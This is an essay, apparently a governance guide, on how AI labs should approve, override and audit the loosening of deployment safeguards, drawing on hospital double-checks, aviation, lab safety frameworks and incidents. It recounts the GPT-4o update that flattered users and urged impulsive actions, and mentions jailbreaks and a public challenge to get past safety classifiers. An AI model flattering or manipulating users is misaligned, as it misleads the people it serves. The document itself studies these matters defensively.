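After both approvals are recorded, the exemption goes to one hospital for a week before the other eleven receive it. A small trial like this is good for catching mistakes. If the exemption reaches the wrong accounts, or the hospital's software sends ten times as many questions as expected, someone should notice within days.

The trial is almost useless for catching deliberate misuse, which might happen once a year or never. A week without problems is evidence that the change works as designed, but very weak evidence that it is safe. The engineer shouldn't present it as evidence of safety when she asks to include the other hospitals.

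The approval should also state in advance what will end the trial, because people who have waited weeks for a change will find reasons to keep it. For this exemption, three events might be enough:

- A user of the account tries to get help with making a poison.
- Someone logs in from outside the hospital's network.
- A week passes in which nobody reads the flagged conversations.

The third event involves no misuse, but without that reading the lab probably wouldn't learn of the first. Whoever is on duty can restore the old setting without asking, because doing so only tightens the rule.

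### What hospitals have learned about double checks

There is little evidence that two people checking something catch more mistakes than one, although hospitals have long acted on that belief. Many require two nurses to verify certain high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes what it calls a classic study comparing single and double checks. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. The double-check rate was 29% lower, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medications, and the researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically.

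Reviews of the wider literature are no more encouraging. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports that a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, does not effectively reduce medication errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that concluded, more cautiously, that there is insufficient evidence that double checks lead to lower error rates than single checks. Most of the studies that review compared did not define independent double-checking or examine how closely nurses followed it. The more cautious conclusion seems right, because a study can't show that a procedure fails if nobody knows whether staff followed it.

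Some results are more favourable to double-checking. The intensive care study also found that it reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of errors in public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. But the audit covered only errors that had already happened, so it can't show how many the second check prevented.

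The way nurses check may explain much of the disagreement. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, which are closer to confirming a colleague's answer. Both kinds can leave the same record on the chart. The review identifies interruptions, high workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't necessary as barriers to proper double-checking.

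*Opioid Room of Horrors* measured what staff did in a simulated hospital room with planted errors and hazards. The typical participant correctly identified or avoided six of eight problems but carried out only one of the seven steps of the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did, and fewer than 30% completed any other step. They could evidently find errors, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain why they skipped most of the double check.

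A second check can also make the first one worse. The oncology paper lists diffusion of responsibility among the objections to double-checking. A nurse who knows that a colleague will also check may be less careful, and the colleague may assume that the first nurse has already checked thoroughly. The same could easily happen with the chemist and the classifier's owner.

Nurses have one advantage over them, because a nurse can compare the drug with a prescription. The chemist has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and with no written answer to check that judgment against, the owner will be tempted to treat the chemist's opinion as the answer.

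### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer mistakenly approves 20% of bad requests. If a second reviewer independently makes mistakes at the same rate, both will miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Out of 50 bad requests, one reviewer would let through 10 and the pair would let through 2.

Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time. The pair misses 20% of bad requests when the second reviewer copies, just as one reviewer would, and 4% when the two decide independently. The average is 12%, or 6 bad requests out of 50, which is three times as many as would get through without copying.

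If each reviewer also takes less care because the other is there, the benefit can vanish:

| Bad requests that get through | Each reviewer misses 20% | Each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent reviewers | 4% | 9% |
| Second copies the first half the time | 12% | 19.5% |

The last figure is almost the same as the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone. If each reviewer's miss rate rose to 40%, the pair would let through 28%, which is more than that one reviewer would. Nobody has measured these rates at an AI lab, so the numbers illustrate how the problem works but don't estimate its size.

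The most direct way to prevent copying is to have the owner record a decision before seeing the chemist's. The two can also check different things. The chemist might check whether the evidence supports the request, while the owner looks for ways someone with a stolen hospital password could exploit it. They would be less likely to make the same mistake, and each would have a job that the other wasn't doing.

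A lab can measure its miss rate by planting a few bad requests each year, much as the hospital simulation planted errors. Staff should know about the practice, and the software must be unable to apply the planted changes. If the owner and the chemist nearly always miss the same requests, one is copying the other's judgment, which wouldn't be visible in the approval records.

Adding reviewers also means that more good requests are refused. If two independent reviewers each wrongly refuse 5% of good requests, they will turn away almost 10% between them. That is acceptable for requests to loosen a chemistry filter, but probably not for a small increase in one customer's usage limit.

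### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Nobody had filed a request to loosen a rule, but the update had gone through several kinds of review, and some testers had sensed that something was wrong.

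OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the review worked. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of test questions and carried out safety evaluations, which focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers also talked to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Then a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

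The test questions generally gave good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its researchers were working on related problems. It had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague doubts, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the A/B test more weight than the testers' concerns.

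The A/B test was a much weaker check than it appeared. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The A/B test in effect measured whether users liked the result, so it was likely to share the training signal's bias. The designers' conversations with the model were the most independent evidence OpenAI had, but their doubts weren't quantified.

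The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reviewer who examined each change separately could have had good reasons to approve them all.

OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The system prompt is useful in an emergency because it is easy to change, but it also needs protection for the same reason.

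Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

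It is easier to endorse qualitative evidence after a failure than to act on it when a launch is due. A lab could make acting on it easier by letting any reviewer pause a change for two working days without having to prove anything. During that time, someone would have to turn the doubt into a test. To check the GPT-4o testers' unease, OpenAI might have run each version through 100 conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea, and counted how often it agreed. If nobody could devise a test in time, the person making the decision would have to answer the doubt in writing.

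### When there is too much to review

Reviewers need time to do their job well, and AI coding tools are giving them more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect.

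Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human review also became thinner. The share of changes on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many times without comment. If reviewers had kept up the same depth as their load doubled, the number of reviews with comments should have risen too. Still, a silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since some changes need no comment.

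He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes soon afterwards. The researchers caution that these measures miss many defects and that they studied only one company, with unusually generous access to AI tools. The result is even less reassuring for deployment rules, because engineers reverse a change when they notice that something has broken, and a loosened filter can let harmful answers through while the product appears to work perfectly.

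*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, although that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These figures show that formal review is far from universal in the industry, but not how often labs review changes to deployment rules, because public code may get less scrutiny than a lab's internal safety settings.

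The obvious response is to hand more of the work to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined a survey with interviews of 24 developers who had heavy review loads, found that developers thought AI review improved quality and speed. But those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up, and developers worried about relying on it too much. It also describes an extreme case at the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid humans to review code.

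An AI reviewer could help by checking whether an edit matches its description or whether test results are missing. It shouldn't count as one of the two approvers for a change that loosens a safeguard. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second review by that model may add little to the first. If the same model also wrote the change, even the first review may not be independent.

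He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review and setting targets for both the depth and coverage of review. For deployment rules, only level 0 changes should skip advance review. The lab can then work out how many of the other requests it can handle. If a level 2 review takes three hours and four qualified people can each spare six hours a week, they can complete eight reviews, enough for four requests with two reviewers each. If ten requests arrive that week, six will have to wait unless the lab finds more reviewers.

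## Handling requests from senior staff and changes to the policy itself

At ten past five on a Thursday, the engineer on call for the cybersecurity classifier gets a message from the vice-president of sales. A bank's security team is coming at eight for a demonstration, the classifier keeps blocking questions about malicious software, and she wants it switched off for the evening. (The case is invented.)

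The engineer has to establish, in order, whether the vice-president really sent the message, whether she has authority over this rule, and whether the change is a good idea. People often let the answer to one question settle the others. For example, an engineer who recognises her voice on the phone may feel that he has permission, even though he knows only who is calling.

### Confirming who is asking

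The engineer should look up the vice-president's number in the company directory and call her. He shouldn't reply to the message or use a number it contains, because either could put him in touch with an impostor. On the call, he should ask her what she wants and for which account, in case someone has altered a genuine request.

Recognizing a senior colleague on a video call isn't enough to verify a request. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

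If the vice-president doesn't answer the call, the filter stays on. The lab should require the same call for every request that arrives outside the ticketing system, so that nobody has to decide whether a particular executive seems suspicious. Better still, she can file the request herself and sign it with her physical security key, which makes the call unnecessary. Neither method shows that she is acting freely or for the reason she gives.

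Anthropic deals with a similar problem in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to think and behave. Anyone can type that they work for Anthropic, so the company tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from it. It also asks Claude to scrutinise requests to unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. Even if a request does come from Anthropic, the company wants Claude to refuse it if it is seriously unethical. On safety, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, and an individual employee can't replace them by proving who he is.

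Claude has no staff directory to check and can't call anyone back to confirm who they are, so a lab shouldn't rely on it to catch an impostor. If an employee edits the system prompt, the new wording appears in the same place as the old, usually with nothing to show whether anyone approved it.

### Deciding whether rank gives authority over the rule

The vice-president can offer the bank a discount or cancel the meeting, but her authority to switch off a classifier depends on the lab's written policy. For each rule in its inventory, the lab should list the roles that can approve a loosening, the roles that can override the reviewers, and the people who must be told about it. This lab's list for the classifier does not include the sales department, so she cannot authorize switching it off.

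Without such a list, the engineer has to guess her authority from her rank, and he will probably overestimate it. A list also helps when she says that the chief executive is fine with the request. She may be reporting him accurately, or he may only have said something vague in passing about making the demonstration go well. The engineer can tell her that the chief executive needs to record the decision himself, which takes a minute if he really made it.

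### Judging the demonstration on its merits

The vice-president fills in the same form that the support engineer used for the hospitals, and the same kind of reviewers assess it. Switching off the filter for one account is a level 2 change because of the harm the model could do without it. The reviewers could read the request without her name, although in a small company they would probably guess who sent it. Her deadline has no bearing on whether the change is safe.

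The form asks what else she tried, and the useful question turns out to be what the bank needs to see. Its security team wants to know whether the model can explain how a piece of malicious software works. Nobody needs the model to write any. The reviewers compare three ways to give the demonstration:

| Option | What the guests could get | What it needs tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier off for the demonstration account | Anything the model will answer, including help with an attack | Full level 2 review |
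| Exemption for explaining existing malicious software, until ten o'clock | Explanations of samples, with logging on and a safeguards engineer in the room | Full level 2 review |
| Twelve questions answered in advance on a closed test copy | Twelve answers that a reviewer has read | Agreement from the test copy's owner and one reviewer's time |

With less than three hours left, the reviewers choose the prepared answers. They can test the exemption properly the following week if the bank is still interested. The vice-president must tell her guests that the live product currently blocks some of these questions, because otherwise she would be selling the bank something it won't receive.

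### Recording an override

She isn't satisfied and calls the chief executive, who wants a live demonstration with the classifier off. If the lab's rules let him override the reviewers on a level 2 request, he still has to sign a short record with his own security key before the software will apply the change. The record contains the reviewers' recommendation in their own words, the risk he accepts, the account the change covers and the time it ends. It also contains his reason, which he must write himself because an assistant can make almost anything sound sensible.

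The override replaces only the reviewers' decision. Logging stays on, someone watches the account, and the old setting returns automatically at ten o'clock.

When the chief executive overrides the reviewers, the software immediately sends the record to the board's safety committee. If the chief executive or the reviewers chose which overrides to report, they would have reasons to leave out the embarrassing ones. The notice won't prevent immediate harm, because the directors may not read it until the next morning, but it makes the chief executive explain himself and lets the directors count the overrides. Twelve in a year would suggest that the rules are wrong or that he ignores them. None would be harder to interpret, because the reviewers may have good judgment or may give way before he has to overrule them.

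A mistake on a level 3 request could contribute to mass casualties, so notice after the fact is too late. The board should hear both sides before anything changes.

### What the companies have published about who decides

OpenAI has described its structure in more detail than most labs. Under its Preparedness Framework, "leadership" means the chief executive or a designee. Leadership appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. The SAG makes recommendations to leadership, which makes the decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

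Leadership can also decide without the SAG. The framework explains that this is so the SAG can't "filibuster", which is a fair concern, since a committee could block a decision by never finishing its review. But the wording is much broader than that concern requires, because it doesn't limit the power to emergencies or missed deadlines. The yearly terms also mean that leadership could replace a member who objected too often by waiting for their term to end, though nothing published suggests that it has done so.

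The board oversees leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require leadership to notify it of every override, and directors can't reverse a decision if they don't know that leadership acted without the SAG.

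More recent wording leaves similar room for discretion. In November 2026, OpenAI said its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board committee. That may only be loose drafting, but a lab's staff need to know whether a review is compulsory.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees how the company carries out the policy. That version required the chief executive and this officer to decide together whether safeguards were sufficient, and to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members hold no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed the Trust to elect a majority of the board. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports,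 must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. None of these newer powers lets it stop a particular change to a classifier, and its strongest influence is over who sits on the board.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework named several, including an AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold. Under version 3.0, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. That sounds closer to a veto than OpenAI's arrangement. But the company hasn't made clear whether Google's executives can overrule the body's decision, or how it would treat a weakened filter on a model already released.

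### Final authority or an independent veto

Supporters of final executive authority can argue that when one person decides, everyone knows whom to blame, whereas committee members can each say they went along with the others. Reviewers also lose little when they refuse a good request, so they may refuse too many. A chief executive sees the whole company, including the customers whom a filter wrongly blocks, and can act when reviewers disagree or take too long.

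Executives sometimes use this authority to be more careful. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Someone needed the authority to impose those delays on teams that wanted to continue.

One argument for an independent veto is that the chief executive, who has final authority, also answers for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, while the people a loosened safeguard might hurt have no say in the decision. A board can reverse the decision, but by then the harm may be done. Reviewers who expect to be overruled will also start to recommend whatever they think the chief executive will accept.

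The person on duty can already tighten a deployment rule without a committee, so speed is the weakest argument for giving executives unrestricted authority over the rules. The vice-president wants her demonstration soon, but nothing else makes it urgent. Accountability is a better argument, but a veto doesn't remove accountability, since the chief executive is still responsible for everything that goes ahead.

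US airlines already use this kind of veto. Federal rules make the captain and a ground-based dispatcher jointly responsible for planning a flight, and each may sign the release only if they believe the flight can be made safely. The captain can still refuse to fly, and can depart from the rules in an in-flight emergency. The dispatcher isn't the captain's subordinate but does work for the airline, which limits the dispatcher's independence.

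A lab could copy the asymmetry by letting one senior safety officer stop a level 3 loosening, but not order one or block a tightening. The veto would lapse after, say, five working days unless the board upheld it, so the officer alone couldn't delay a change indefinitely. The board should appoint the officer, and any dismissal should require its approval, because the veto would mean little if the chief executive could dismiss the officer for using it.

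### How often people defer to authority

Even excellent rules about overrides will go unused if a lab's engineers switch off the filter as soon as a vice-president asks. Charles Hofling and colleagues tested a similar situation in hospitals in 1966. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses who didn't know him and told each to give a patient on her ward 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone.

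Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the pills, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other qualified nurses and 21 students, ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would not have complied. A lab that surveys its engineers on whether they would refuse an improper request will probably get the same reassuring answer.

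The result shows a failure to check identity as much as deference, since the nurses accepted a stranger's word that he was a doctor. It also may not apply to nurses in general as much as it seems to. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose. Both studies were small, and the second changed several conditions at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

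Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s suggest that people are more likely to refuse an authority when their peers refuse too. In one version, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they were told were electric shocks, up to the highest level. When two actors posing as participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 continued to the highest level. Some participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake, and people may behave differently at work than in a laboratory. Still, the difference suggests that a second engineer on the call who is willing to object could help, even if she has no formal power.

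Aviation has dealt with the problem for longer. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a study of 37 airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of them. Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so one would expect about half. In 31 of the accidents, crew members failed to monitor or challenge an error adequately. A plausible explanation for the imbalance is that captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct captains. But the study included no uneventful flights, so it doesn't show how often crews stayed silent and landed safely.

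Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. United Airlines introduced a comprehensive programme in 1981. A first officer learns to state the concern, propose an action and, if the captain doesn't respond, become more forceful. Under some airlines' procedures, the first officer takes control after two unanswered challenges. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined the results of 16 evaluations and found large effects on participants' attitudes and behaviour, and a smaller effect on knowledge. They couldn't show that the training prevented accidents, because accidents are so rare that an effect would be very hard to measure, and flying improved in many other ways over the same decades.

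A lab could easily borrow the method. The engineer needs a practised sentence, such as "I can't apply that without an approved request, but I'll open one with you now." Once or twice a year, an executive could make an improper request as a drill, and all staff would know that this might happen. But if the vice-president complains to the engineer's manager after a drill or a real refusal, the whole team will learn that refusing can get them into trouble.

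Labs shouldn't rely on training alone. Software that requires two approvals protects the engineer because he can truthfully say he can't make the change alone. The nurses in Hofling's study lacked this protection because they could get the drug themselves.

### The joint safety board and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. Two disputes about the board show how a leader can avoid a review without openly overruling anyone.

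The first concerned tests in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that, without the board's approval, Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine there that contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. It then corrected itself, saying that some small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

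The second dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model didn't need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said that. Hagey also reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, one of the directors, found documentation for only one.

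Toner has said publicly that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI responded by pointing to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024, the company reported the firm's conclusion that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, and the summary didn't address whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the joint board's approval.

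The two accounts can't be reconciled from public evidence, and an honest misunderstanding between the chief executive and his lawyers is possible. But a lab could settle such a question with one line, signed by the lawyer, giving the model's name and the reason the rule doesn't apply. Deciding that a review isn't required has the same practical effect as granting an exemption, so the decision should come in writing from the rule's owner, never second-hand from the person who wants to launch.

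Murati did what the engineer should do when someone tells him that the chief executive has agreed. She checked with the supposed source.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's disputed chatbot rules had gone through formal review. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the chatbots could say. It listed romantic or sensual conversation with children as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

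This case suggests that requiring more signatures may not solve the problem, since several departments signed and the passage still stayed in. Perhaps nobody read that page of a very long document closely, or perhaps the reviewers knew what the company's leaders wanted.

Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's role is disputed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that he had pushed for fewer restrictions on the chatbots to make them more engaging, and Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards. In January 2026, a case brought by New Mexico's attorney general made internal messages public. In some of them, staff wrote that Zuckerberg wanted a less restrictive approach than they had proposed and had decided against controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off.

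Meta accused the attorney general of selecting documents to mislead. It said the same documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit conversations away from younger users. The messages do support that, and a person can want more freedom for adults while also wanting to protect children.

Much of this evidence is what employees wrote about the chief executive's views. Staff who receive a decision secondhand can't question its reasoning, and they may enforce a looser version than he intended. If Zuckerberg did reject the controls, a signed override would have recorded his reasons and what the safety staff had told him. If he didn't, requiring one would have stopped anyone from invoking his name to end the argument.

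### Changing the policy instead of asking for an exception

Instead of asking for an exemption each time a bank visits, the vice-president can persuade the company to redefine dangerous cyber assistance so that it no longer includes explaining malicious software. Unlike the override, which would have ended at ten o'clock, the new definition would have no end date, would apply to every customer and would leave no exceptions for an auditor to count. It might also be a better rule, because a policy that needs constant exceptions is probably badly written.

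Anthropic made a change of this kind in May 2025. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, which governs the protection of model weights, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

In its public log of versions, Anthropic calls the change a minor revision of a footnote and refers readers to the policy's changelog for details. A reasonable argument for the change is that no lab has shown it can stop a determined employee with access to systems that process the weights, and a promise that a company can't keep misleads people. But the change is harder to defend as minor because the company narrowed the promise just before it had to meet it.

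The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, was much larger. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

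Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, developers should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. This could detect an executive who goes around the rules, but it offers weaker protection than controls that prevent an executive from doing so.

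Outside opinion on the rewrite is divided. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. It welcomes the new risk reports and published safety goals but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that it abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they don't replace a commitment, which is meant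 to hold even if intentions change.

A clause in OpenAI's policy lets it loosen its safeguard requirements in a given area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that they are. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

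The reasoning is sound up to a point, since a filter protects few people if an equally capable model will answer the same question elsewhere. But if OpenAI's classifier catches 95% of harmful conversations and a rival's catches 60%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. The only limit would then be the leadership's judgment about overall risk. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old level if the rival improves. By contrast, in an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to follow its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

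Companies can also change what a framework covers. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described the company as no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules and by investigating influence operations. That may be the right approach, but questions about persuasion no longer go to the SAG under the framework.

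A rewrite can also tighten rules, and OpenAI presented its most recent one that way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite under way in August 2026 came after OpenAI's Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a wider tightening and that the breach was not the only cause. The 2025 version had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, and would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level and required stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI had left the standard for later, it had to write it while a valuable model was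 waiting, when it is harder to be strict.

Leaders can weaken a review without changing the policy's wording by reorganising the people who carry it out. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI denied this and said the research leaders for each main risk reported to its head of safety. Both descriptions could fit the same reorganisation. The review of a request to loosen a rule is weaker if the people assessing the request no longer work separately from the team that made it.

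OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, has a clearer procedure for changes than the Preparedness Framework. It lists who may propose an update, including the SAG, the general counsel and executive leadership, and puts the legal department in charge of the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the board's safety committee "for oversight" and publishes its justification within 30 days of the update. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews proposed changes and leadership decides, as with any other recommendation. Under both frameworks, the public learns of a weaker rule after it takes effect, and neither document requires the directors to approve it first.

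A lab should treat any policy change that loosens a rule as a level 3 request. The proposal would show the old and new wording side by side and list everything the old version would block that the new one would allow. The board would have to approve the change, and the lab would publish it at least 30 days before it took effect. Requests already waiting for a decision would stay under the old rule, so the vice-president couldn't get Thursday's demonstration approved by changing the policy the day before.

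## Granting and ending exemptions for staff, contractors and tests

Most people who need a rule loosened need an exemption rather than a new policy. An exemption lifts a safeguard only for named people or uses. The twelve hospitals got one for questions about treating poisoning. Because an exemption covers few people, hardly anyone else notices it, and it is easy to forget.

### Who needs fewer safeguards

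Safety researchers have the clearest case for an exemption, because they can't tell how much a safeguard protects without seeing what the model does without it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes one such comparison. Anthropic had invited the public to get past an early version of its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. It scored the successful answers, and a helpful-only model's answers to the same questions, by the useful details they contained. The helpful-only model did better on seven of the eight, which suggests that people who beat the classifiers often got less detail than the model could have given. Part of the difference may be because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer.

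Outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), need to know what a model can do when it fully complies with requests. Red-teamers, the contractors a lab hires to attack its model, may need to see how the model behaves without filters. Some customers, such as toxicologists, do legitimate work that a classifier may flag as dangerous. Incident responders sometimes have to replay an attack to find out what the attacker obtained.

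Staff, contractors and testers don't all need the same exemption. Someone exempt from a classifier is still subject to the refusals that the model learned in training. A helpful-only model lacks those refusals, but the classifier may still apply to the person using it. Having both exemptions removes both safeguards, so the lab should require a reason for each exemption.

The researcher who was only curious about a helpful-only model has no project that needs it. The reviewer can offer him transcripts that a colleague has collected, or let him send ten questions to the team that runs the model. Either would probably satisfy him without leaving an unused account behind.

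### What an exemption record contains

Suppose he comes back a month later with a real project. He wants to measure how much a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, reduces the quality of the model's answers about chemistry. His record might look like this:

- **Person:** the researcher, by name, with no right to share the account
- **Purpose:** comparing 300 chemistry answers with and without the jailbreak
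- **Model:** the helpful-only version of the current model, but not of its successor
- **Safeguards removed:** trained refusals, and blocking by the chemistry classifier
- **Substitute controls:** a closed environment without internet access, a recording of every conversation, and a chemist who reads whatever the classifier flags within one working day
- **Approvers:** the head of safeguards research and the classifier's owner
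- **Expiry:** in 30 days, or when he has his 300 answers

The purpose is specific enough for someone to check later. If the logs show 4,000 conversations, or a long series of questions about computer viruses, the person with the exemption has done something the approvers didn't agree to, whereas a purpose as broad as "safety research" would have covered both.

The classifier in this example keeps running and recording its scores after it stops blocking. Blocking and recording should always have separate switches, because a researcher who needs unfiltered answers rarely needs recording turned off too.

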